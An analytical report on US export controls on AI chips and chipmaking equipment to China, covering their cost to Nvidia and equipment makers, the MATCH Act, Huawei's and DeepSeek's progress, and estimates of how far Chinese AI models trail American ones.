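Nvidia's accounts so far give this argument little support, because the company has enough spare cash to lose Chinese sales without cutting research. In the quarter of the H20 charge, it spent $4.0 billion on research and development, 47% more than a year earlier and about 9% of its revenue. At that rate, the $8 billion in sales it expected to lose in the following quarter would have funded about $720 million of research. But Nvidia also spent $14.1 billion buying back its own shares in the quarter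 of the charge. In its latest quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its total operating expenses, which include research, marketing and administration.

Applied Materials has less cash to spare, but it too returned more to shareholders in fiscal 2025 ($6.3 billion) than it spent on research (about $3.6 billion).

But a company's research budget depends on how many customers a new product could reach as well as on cash in hand. It will spend less on developing a machine that it may not be allowed to sell in its largest market. This matters more to Lam and KLA, which make about a third of their sales in China, than to Nvidia, whose other markets have grown fast. If demand for AI chips fell, it could matter to Nvidia too.

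### Does someone else buy the chip?

Supporters of the controls reply that AI chips are in short supply, so if Nvidia cannot sell one to China, it will sell it to someone else. They argue that the controls therefore cost the company almost nothing and get chips to American customers sooner.

Nvidia's own statements support this. In November 2025 Kress said that "the clouds are sold out" and that customers were fully using even Nvidia's older chips, according to Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*. In August 2026 she forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in the financial year ending January 2028. Customers' forecasts suggested it would double, but Nvidia could not get enough parts, and she expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that financial year, according to FactSet.

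Nvidia's revenue for the last two quarters and its forecast for the current one add up to $342 billion, so the gap between 70% and 100% of a full year's revenue is well over $100 billion. Huang said in August 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year and might grow by 50% a year. Even if he was right, the Chinese market in 2027 would be only about as large as the demand that Nvidia already expects to leave unmet elsewhere. Most chips sold to China would therefore be chips that other customers would have bought.

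The aftermath of the H20 ban points the same way. Sales of the chip fell by $4 billion from one quarter to the next, but Nvidia's total revenue from data-centre computing chips fell by just 1%, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* (2025). Growth in sales of other chips made up for nearly all of the loss. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, so this does not show that the ban cost Nvidia nothing.

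The reply does not cover chips that a company has already built for China, as the $4.5 billion charge shows. Supply can also grow over time. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If Nvidia could count on Chinese customers, it could order still more, and its suppliers would have reason to build more factories. The longer a ban lasts, the more it could reduce the total number of chips made.

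Nvidia could probably also charge everyone more if Chinese companies were bidding for the same chips. If so, part of what Nvidia loses under the controls goes, through lower prices, to the American cloud companies and AI developers that buy from it.

The New York Fed researchers found that suppliers who lost Chinese customers did not replace them. This is consistent with the argument that chips in short supply can be sold to other buyers, because most of those suppliers had no queue of buyers waiting. That argument applies to AI chips in the present boom, not to export controls in general.

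### When allies keep selling

Equipment makers face a different problem because foreign competitors can sell similar machines. If Applied Materials may not supply a Chinese plant and Tokyo Electron may, the plant still gets its machine and the American company loses the sale. American firms also may not service machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is a Republican sponsor of the MATCH Act, calls this "Allied Asymmetry".

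The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, which supports the bill, goes further and says Dutch and Japanese companies "do not have the same restrictions" on selling to China. That is partly true. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it now requires licences for many of the older ones that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The main dispute is over "immersion" DUV machines, which shine the light through a thin layer of water to print finer lines. Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of them and can use them to make advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes.

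It is harder to establish how much business American firms have lost to allies. In October 2025 the House committee on competition with China reported that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion with the five largest equipment makers (Applied, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron) in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The American companies shared in that growth, as the table above shows, but they lost business at the most advanced Chinese plants. ChinaTalk says servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. This looks too high, at least for ASML, because servicing and upgrades for all its customers worldwide make up only about a quarter of its sales.

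#### What the Match Act would require

The Match Act would give allies a deadline to adopt American limits. By 9 December 2026 it was in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the text that its sponsors introduced in April, works like this:

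- Within 60 days, officials would list the equipment that China cannot make in large numbers at a comparable standard. The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine.
- Allies would then have until day 150 to ban their companies from selling or servicing this equipment anywhere in China.
- They would also have to block supplies and servicing of any kind to plants that make advanced chips, and to all plants of certain companies. These include Huawei, China's leading chipmaker SMIC and every Chinese equipment maker.
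- If an ally did not comply, the United States would impose the limits itself. It would claim authority over any foreign machine that contained even a trace of controlled American content, or chips made with American technology.
- The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

Plants in China that foreign companies such as Samsung already own would be exempt. The definition of servicing is broad enough to cover software updates, training and advice over the phone. Tom's Hardware reported that lawmakers have since removed a blanket ban on tools for etching at very low temperatures.

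For ASML, this would mean selling no immersion machines to Chinese-owned plants and abandoning the ones already there. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that €5 billion to €7 billion of sales, or 15% to 21% of ASML's 2025 total, are at risk. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, puts the figure at up to $9 billion. But Morningstar also thinks ASML could sell most of those machines to other customers because demand is so strong, so the argument that short supply limits lost sales may apply to ASML as well as to Nvidia.

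#### The objections

The Dutch government objects mainly on principle. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, and said Europe must decide its own economic future. His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against the act.

Allies have resisted such restrictions before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk describes the episode but thinks the comparison is weak, because Washington has been negotiating over chip equipment for years and a ban would hurt certain companies without threatening Europe's energy supply. That seems fair, although the Dutch government clearly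 regards ASML as more than an ordinary company.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect, because the engineers who maintain the machines in China are mostly Chinese and could keep doing so for new employers. Parts would be harder to replace, but Chinese suppliers could provide some of them. China's own etching and deposition machines are already at or near the level that advanced chips require. Its lithography machines are not, so a ban might set China back for years in that area.

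This last point matters for American firms because Lam and Applied sell etching and deposition equipment. If Tokyo Electron had to leave the Chinese plants that are closed to the two American firms, its business there would probably go to Chinese competitors. The act also requires Washington to extend its bans to all the listed equipment, so American companies could lose more sales. They would compete on equal terms with rivals from allied countries, but in a smaller market.

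ChinaTalk also describes the act as nearly permanent, since a president could not undo it alone, but the House text as introduced would expire after five years.

### The satellite precedent

Industry groups often cite commercial satellites as a warning. During the 1990s the government moved them from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more permissive list. Congress ordered them back onto the munitions list after it emerged that two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. The change took effect in March 1999.

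From then on, a company needed State Department approval to export a communications satellite, even to a close ally, and often to discuss its design with a foreign customer. Foreign satellites containing listed American parts needed US permission too. The French manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space began to market a satellite without such parts, and China launched several of them. The rule therefore pushed customers towards a foreign supplier and did not keep modern satellites off Chinese rockets.

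People still disagree about how much market share American satellite makers lost because of the 1999 rule change. Supporters of reform in Congress said the American share of the world market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Another widely used estimate was a fall from 83% to 50% after 1999. The first comparison starts four years before the rule changed, so it includes any decline that was already under way. Both include the collapse in telecoms investment after 2000, which sharply reduced satellite orders, and the rise of government-supported European manufacturers. Customers also order only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so a few contracts can shift the share by many percentage points.

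Estimates of lost sales vary just as widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' lobby group, estimated them at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year. Space companies later surveyed by the Commerce Department attributed $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales to export controls over the four years from 2009 to 2012, or at most $500 million a year. The two estimates cover different years and the second relies on the companies' own judgement, but the companies reported far smaller losses than the lobby group did, even though they had a reason to complain.

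In 2012 the Defense and State departments concluded that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. Congress restored the president's power to remove them from the list, and the administration did so in 2014. The ban on exporting them to China remained.

The satellite rule hurt American companies by making their products harder for customers everywhere to buy, at a time when European companies could offer a good substitute. Controls on AI chips leave most allied customers free to buy, and outside China no foreign company sells a chip that could easily replace Nvidia's. The equipment makers are in a position closer to that of the satellite makers because they have strong foreign rivals. But they have lost only Chinese customers, while the satellite makers also lost customers in Europe.

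## Does selling chips to China keep it dependent or help it catch up?

Nvidia can find other buyers for most of the chips it doesn't sell to China, so lost revenue alone is a weak argument for letting it sell there. Supporters of sales have a more ambitious argument about the software that Chinese developers use and about Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

Jensen Huang told investors in May 2025 that China already had AI, and that the question was whether it would run on American technology. He often says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. Programs they write for Nvidia's chips will run best on American hardware wherever people use them. If they can't buy those chips, Huang argues, they will write for Huawei's, and Huawei will have better software to offer customers abroad.

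David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued in July 2025 that a ban on even weakened chips would give Huawei the whole Chinese market, and that Huawei would use the profits to expand and compete abroad. Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" implies another benefit of selling chips, since a country that relies on American chips has something to lose if Washington stops selling them.

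That leverage is limited because a chip keeps working after the sale, so Washington can only threaten to block future deliveries. When it carries out the threat, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies have more reason to prepare for the next ban.

### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

CUDA is software that Nvidia introduced in 2006 to let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. It is free, but Nvidia supports it only on its own chips. Most AI developers seldom write CUDA code directly. They describe a model in a toolkit such as PyTorch, which breaks the work into operations such as multiplying two grids of numbers. For each operation, PyTorch calls a "kernel", a small program that engineers have tuned to a particular chip. Other Nvidia software moves data between chips and helps find faults.

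Huawei's equivalent is called CANN. If a model uses only standard operations, and Huawei has written good kernels for them, a developer can move it to Huawei's Ascend chips with few changes. The move is harder for leading developers, who write many of their own kernels to gain speed and have to rewrite them for a chip with a different layout. They must also reorganise how thousands of chips share the work and check that the results still match, because small rounding differences can build up and ruin a weeks-long training run. As long as they use both kinds of chip, they must maintain two versions of the code.

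The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has about 76% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H100 on paper. Developers running finished models on it got about 60% of the H100's speed, and more with hand-written kernels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*. Training was harder. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Another Epoch AI analysis describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented.

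Switching chips does take work, but much of it needs doing only once, and developers can share it. If DeepSeek publishes a fast kernel for Ascend, other Chinese companies do not have to write their own.

### The case against selling

Opponents of sales point out that China has skilled researchers and plenty of electricity but is short of computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and argued that the lasting American advantage was in the total number and quality of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about scale, saying that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs and that training a leading model might take millions by 2030. If the American lead does depend on chips, selling them to China directly reduces it.

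They also doubt that American sales would make Beijing give up on its own chips. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei released CANN in 2018, a year before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and four years before it restricted AI chips. Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence throughout 2024, yet Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips that year, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

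Sacks's supporters could reply that Huawei would have grown even faster without competition from the H20. Huawei did ship more chips in 2025, about 805,000, but by then Beijing was also steering buyers away from Nvidia.

### What Huawei can make

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, September 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The full Epoch AI report behind this summary converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its total processing performance by that of an Nvidia H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch's error range most favourable to Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

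Epoch arrived at 1.5 million chips by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source:

| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory | Arithmetic power compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese | about half |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from stockpiles or smuggling | about three quarters |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about half |
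| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | about half |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

The newer 950 is weaker than the 910C on this measure. TSMC made many of the processors in the 910C, but Huawei now depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Larger processors are also more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably made the processors in the 950 smaller to get more working chips from each wafer.

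Epoch estimates that Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That is hardly more than this year and about 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate leaves out smuggled memory and the slower type used in the 950PR, so Huawei may well do better. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese memory production rises 18-fold, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than Nvidia makes now.

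These limits weaken Sacks's argument about money. Huawei already sells what it can make, and extra profits won't buy it ASML's most advanced machines. The profits could still help in the longer term by paying for new chip designs and giving Chinese memory makers a reason to build factories.

Huawei's best way to make up for weak chips is to connect more of them. Its Atlas 950 system is designed to link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 with its fastest connections. But data moving between distant chips in Huawei's system must pass through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the system works.

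### What 600,000 H200s would add

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources reported in Hong Kong in November would add 68% to the computing power that Huawei makes in 2026, which is 880,000 H100-equivalents. These chips equal about eight months of Huawei's production and less than ten days of Nvidia's.

| Number of H200s | Where the number comes from | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output | Compared with Nvidia's 2026 output |
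|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | Roughly what Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales last quarter could have bought | 8% | 0.3% |
| 600,000 | Reported stock in Hong Kong | 68% | 2.6% |
| 3 million | Scenario from the Council on Foreign Relations | 341% | 13% |

The percentages depend on which companies are included and how output is measured. If other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, added a third to Huawei's output, the Hong Kong stock would equal about half of the total. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of TPP, the stock would equal about three quarters of Huawei's 2026 output, based on Epoch's estimates of how many chips of each type Huawei will make. A million H20s would add only 150,000 H100-equivalents, but their memory bandwidth would exceed that of all the chips Huawei makes this year.

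The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch's figures for Huawei are consistent with that. The Council also says Huawei would still make less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027. On Epoch's figures, this is true only if Huawei's output is limited to chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, because a hundred times its total output would be almost four times what Nvidia makes this year.

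#### One data centre against another

One example of the gap is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much electricity the computers could use, looked for moving fans and water vapour to see which buildings were running, and used Huawei's past sales to judge which chips were inside.

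They concluded that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in all. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.1 million according to Epoch AI, about 14 times as many. Horinger's total could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about 13% of Colossus 2's.

Comparing single sites can mislead, since China could spread its chips over many places. But Cottier and Bye searched for larger Chinese sites and found only two likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. The gap may also grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028, when Epoch AI expects Meta's largest site to have 3.7 million.

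The stock of H200s in Hong Kong is enough for more than seven sites the size of Horinger. Three million H200s would be enough for more than two sites the size of Colossus 2, if China could power the chips and Beijing allowed their import.

### Beijing has limited its own purchases

Beijing has repeatedly held its companies back from buying chips that Washington allowed, although both sides of the American debate tended to assume that China would buy them. In the summer of 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that in September regulators told large internet companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese chips. When President Trump approved the H200 the next month, Sacks himself said that China was rejecting it because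 it wanted semiconductor independence.

Beijing allows limited imports of the H200 for training AI models, where Huawei is weakest. Most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which can't supply the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

Supporters of sales can say that Beijing would not restrict chip imports unless it thought they would hurt Huawei, which is what Sacks predicted. That is a fair point about the competition, but the restrictions also mean that Washington can't create dependence by itself. As long as Beijing controls what enters the country, it can import enough chips to help its AI developers and keep the rest of the market for Chinese chipmakers.

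For now, imported Nvidia chips would probably add to China's computing power while taking few sales from Huawei. Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Prices also suggest a shortage. A Chinese university's purchase record from October lists two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, according to *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026).

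Huawei is still seeking foreign customers. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei's cloud business was offering computing on Ascend 950 chips overseas. This lets Huawei compete abroad without exporting chips.

### DeepSeek moves to Ascend

Huang's prediction about software has held up better than the prediction about sales. In September 2025 DeepSeek released a model that supported Huawei's CANN software at launch, Tom's Hardware reported. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) says that DeepSeek's V4 model could run on Ascend chips in April 2026, whereas Chinese developers had relied almost exclusively on Nvidia's CUDA. At the end of September DeepSeek published Ascend versions of several core programs, including those that multiply grids of numbers and pass data between chips.

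TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December, Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. In a two-hour sample, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second. The wait was short partly because DeepSeek had most of the input stored from earlier requests and didn't need to process it again. DeepSeek has released its code for running the model on Ascend chips under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

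The same code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek has so far done much of the work of switching without abandoning Nvidia, so it can use whichever chips it can get.

TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that DeepSeek intended to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That would be roughly the size of Horinger and take half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek plans to use them to answer users and has no plans to train models on them.

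This division of work fits the hardware. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's B300 offers more than three times as much arithmetic performance per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Running a model depends heavily on memory, so a Chinese company gives up less by using Ascend chips to run models than to train them.

However, training on Huawei's Ascend chips is becoming possible. Huawei used only Ascend 910Bs to pretrain openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance* reports that a team that included Huawei has also used 910Cs for the later stages of training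 on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Huawei took part in both projects, so they do not show that an outside developer could do the same without its help.

Specialists disagree about how good Huawei's software is now. Epoch puts CANN years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. They wrote a month after Epoch and had DeepSeek's new programs to examine, which may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek's live service supports their view for running models, but its reluctance to train on Ascend supports Epoch's.

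It is also hard to know how much the American controls caused this shift. Epoch agrees with Huang that the controls push developers onto Ascend chips, where they find faults that Huawei can then fix. But Shan and Patel point to pressure from inside China as well as outside, and Beijing would probably have pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei even if Nvidia had been free to sell.

### What would favour each side

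For now, the evidence favours those who oppose selling powerful chips to China. China is so short of computing power that a few hundred thousand H200s would matter a great deal to it, though the sales would matter very little to Nvidia. Huawei can't make up the shortfall soon, and Beijing limits any dependence that sales might create.

That could change if Huawei had chips to spare. If Beijing lifted its import limits and Chinese companies then cancelled Ascend orders or stopped updating their Ascend code, Huawei would have to cut prices or production, and Sacks would have good evidence that American sales hold it back. If Huawei instead kept selling everything it made while China imported H200s, the imports would only add to China's total supply of chips.

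Training is the best test of Huang's argument about software. If DeepSeek or another outside developer trained a leading model on Ascend without Huawei's engineers, and developers in other countries began using its code, the controls would have helped to create the rival he warned about. It would count against his argument if Chinese companies kept moving their training to Ascend even with access to plenty of H200s.

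Memory production will show whether Huawei can grow as its supporters hope. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out this year, so a large rise in Huawei's output in 2027 would mean that Chinese factories had improved faster than Epoch forecast, that smuggling had increased, or that Huawei had found a way to manage with slower memory. Only the first would show that China was close to replacing the American-controlled supply chain.

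## Have the restrictions slowed Chinese AI?

Leading Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The chip controls probably account for some of that delay, but it is hard to say how much.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

There is no China without controls to compare with. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a commentary by the historian Chris Miller, tries to imagine one. Miller argues that SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019, bought many more and probably become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Such an exercise is harder for AI models, because developers in the two countries differ in more than their chips. Chinese start-ups also have less money, as Brookings points out. Private investors put $285.9 billion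 into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, which The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) summarises. (That comparison leaves out state funding and what large companies spend on themselves. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years.)

The controls also took effect slowly. Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's H800 chip until October 2023 and its H20 until April 2025, and these chips last for years. Developers could also rent Nvidia chips abroad, and some obtained smuggled ones. A strong Chinese model may therefore reflect this access to chips rather than show that chips don't matter.

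Better algorithms can hide a shortage too, because they let a developer reach the same result with less computing power. Suppose the leading developer's "effective" computing power (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) grows by a factor of G each year. A rival with equally good algorithms but k times less computing power would then be behind by:

lag in years = log k ÷ log G

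If G is 10, a rival with a quarter of the computing power is about seven months behind, and one with a tenth is a year behind. The growth rate is an assumption, but the formula shows why a severe chip shortage might delay a developer by months rather than decades.

Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimated that the controls could leave China with chips up to 23.6 times weaker than Nvidia's best, if nobody got around them. Under the same growth assumption, a Chinese developer with as many chips as its American rival, each 23.6 times weaker, would be about 16 months behind, which is much more than the measured gap.

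### How far behind Chinese models are

The most detailed official measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) concluded on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam. It gave each model an ability score, θ, and each question a difficulty score, δ, and assumed that:

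probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scored the ability of 35 models and the difficulty of the questions in 16 sets, choosing the scores that best fitted the models' actual results and giving equal weight to five fields. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then plotted each model's ability against its release date, drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and measured the time between the lines.

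DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some tests and far behind on others:

| Test | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% |

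DeepSeek's own report put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. The two estimates differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and it kept PortBench private so that no developer could train on the questions. But its estimate also depends on giving each field equal weight. DeepSeek took nine tests, including only one on hacking and one on abstract reasoning, yet those two fields make up two fifths of the total. It scored below 50% on both tests. CAISI also belongs to the same department as BIS, which has an interest in showing that its controls work.

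Epoch AI's average of seven months comes from its own index of many benchmarks, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. It varies with the models compared. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3, above the 144.0 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, which implies a gap of about four months. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from April, so it was more than seven months behind. Each score has a margin of error of roughly three points, which is larger than either of these differences.

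Developers release models at irregular intervals, so an analyst also has to decide which models to compare. If a Chinese model's capability falls between that of two American models, comparing it with the stronger one understates the time gap and comparing it with the weaker one overstates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the data, as CAISI does.

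#### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Stanford's report, as cited by Business Today (2026). In May 2023, American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by 2.7%. The 2023 figures are differences in test scores and the 2026 figure is a percentage lead, so they aren't directly comparable. Scores also bunch together once a test becomes easy for all the models, as OTIS-AIME-2025 has.

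The gap has changed less when measured in months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading closed models at the start of 2025, and four to seven months behind in a later analysis, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI separately estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Neither comparison separates models by country, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

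| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| UK AISI: open and closed models | Start of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI: open and closed models | Later analysis | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI: open and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |

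Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is the best evidence that China has caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages, and finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

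K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test using a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the program, but the best American models did so for 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate how many months behind K3 was.

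Since early 2025, the gap has mostly been between four and eight months, although K3 briefly came closer on some everyday tasks. A steady gap in months can still mean a growing difference in ability if American models are improving at an increasing rate.

### What DeepSeek proved

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. A week later, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day, as investors feared AI developers would need fewer chips.

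The $6 million was the cost of the final training run for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours of H800 time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.6 million. That figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips. DeepSeek later said the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

Opponents of the controls saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the restrictions limit China's computing power but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong model cheaply. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the restrictions were a "selection pressure" that forced Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which gave them an advantage.

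Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had trained on H800 chips, which Washington had allowed it to buy, so R1 mostly showed that the 2022 limits were too loose. Anthropic favours stricter controls, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older and that its low cost fitted the usual fall in prices. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

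DeepSeek did save computing power, but the savings did not give China a lasting advantage over American developers, who could read its published methods and apply them to far more chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that demand for computing power did not fall after R1, so investors were wrong to expect that it would.

DeepSeek's later record suggests that a shortage of chips did hold it back. It had to restrict access to its paid service soon after releasing R1, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. It tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips and failed. By November 2025, the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested came from Moonshot, and DeepSeek did not release V4 until April 2026.

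V4 was still efficient. It cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared them. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. That is a useful saving, but much smaller than many people inferred from the $6 million figure.

### What researchers have found

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky, Lou, Sun and Evans studied how programmers reacted to American policy announcements by counting "forks" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a personal copy of a project that a programmer can change. Around major American policy events, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, while forks of US-associated projects rose by 0.012. The difference was largest around new chip controls.

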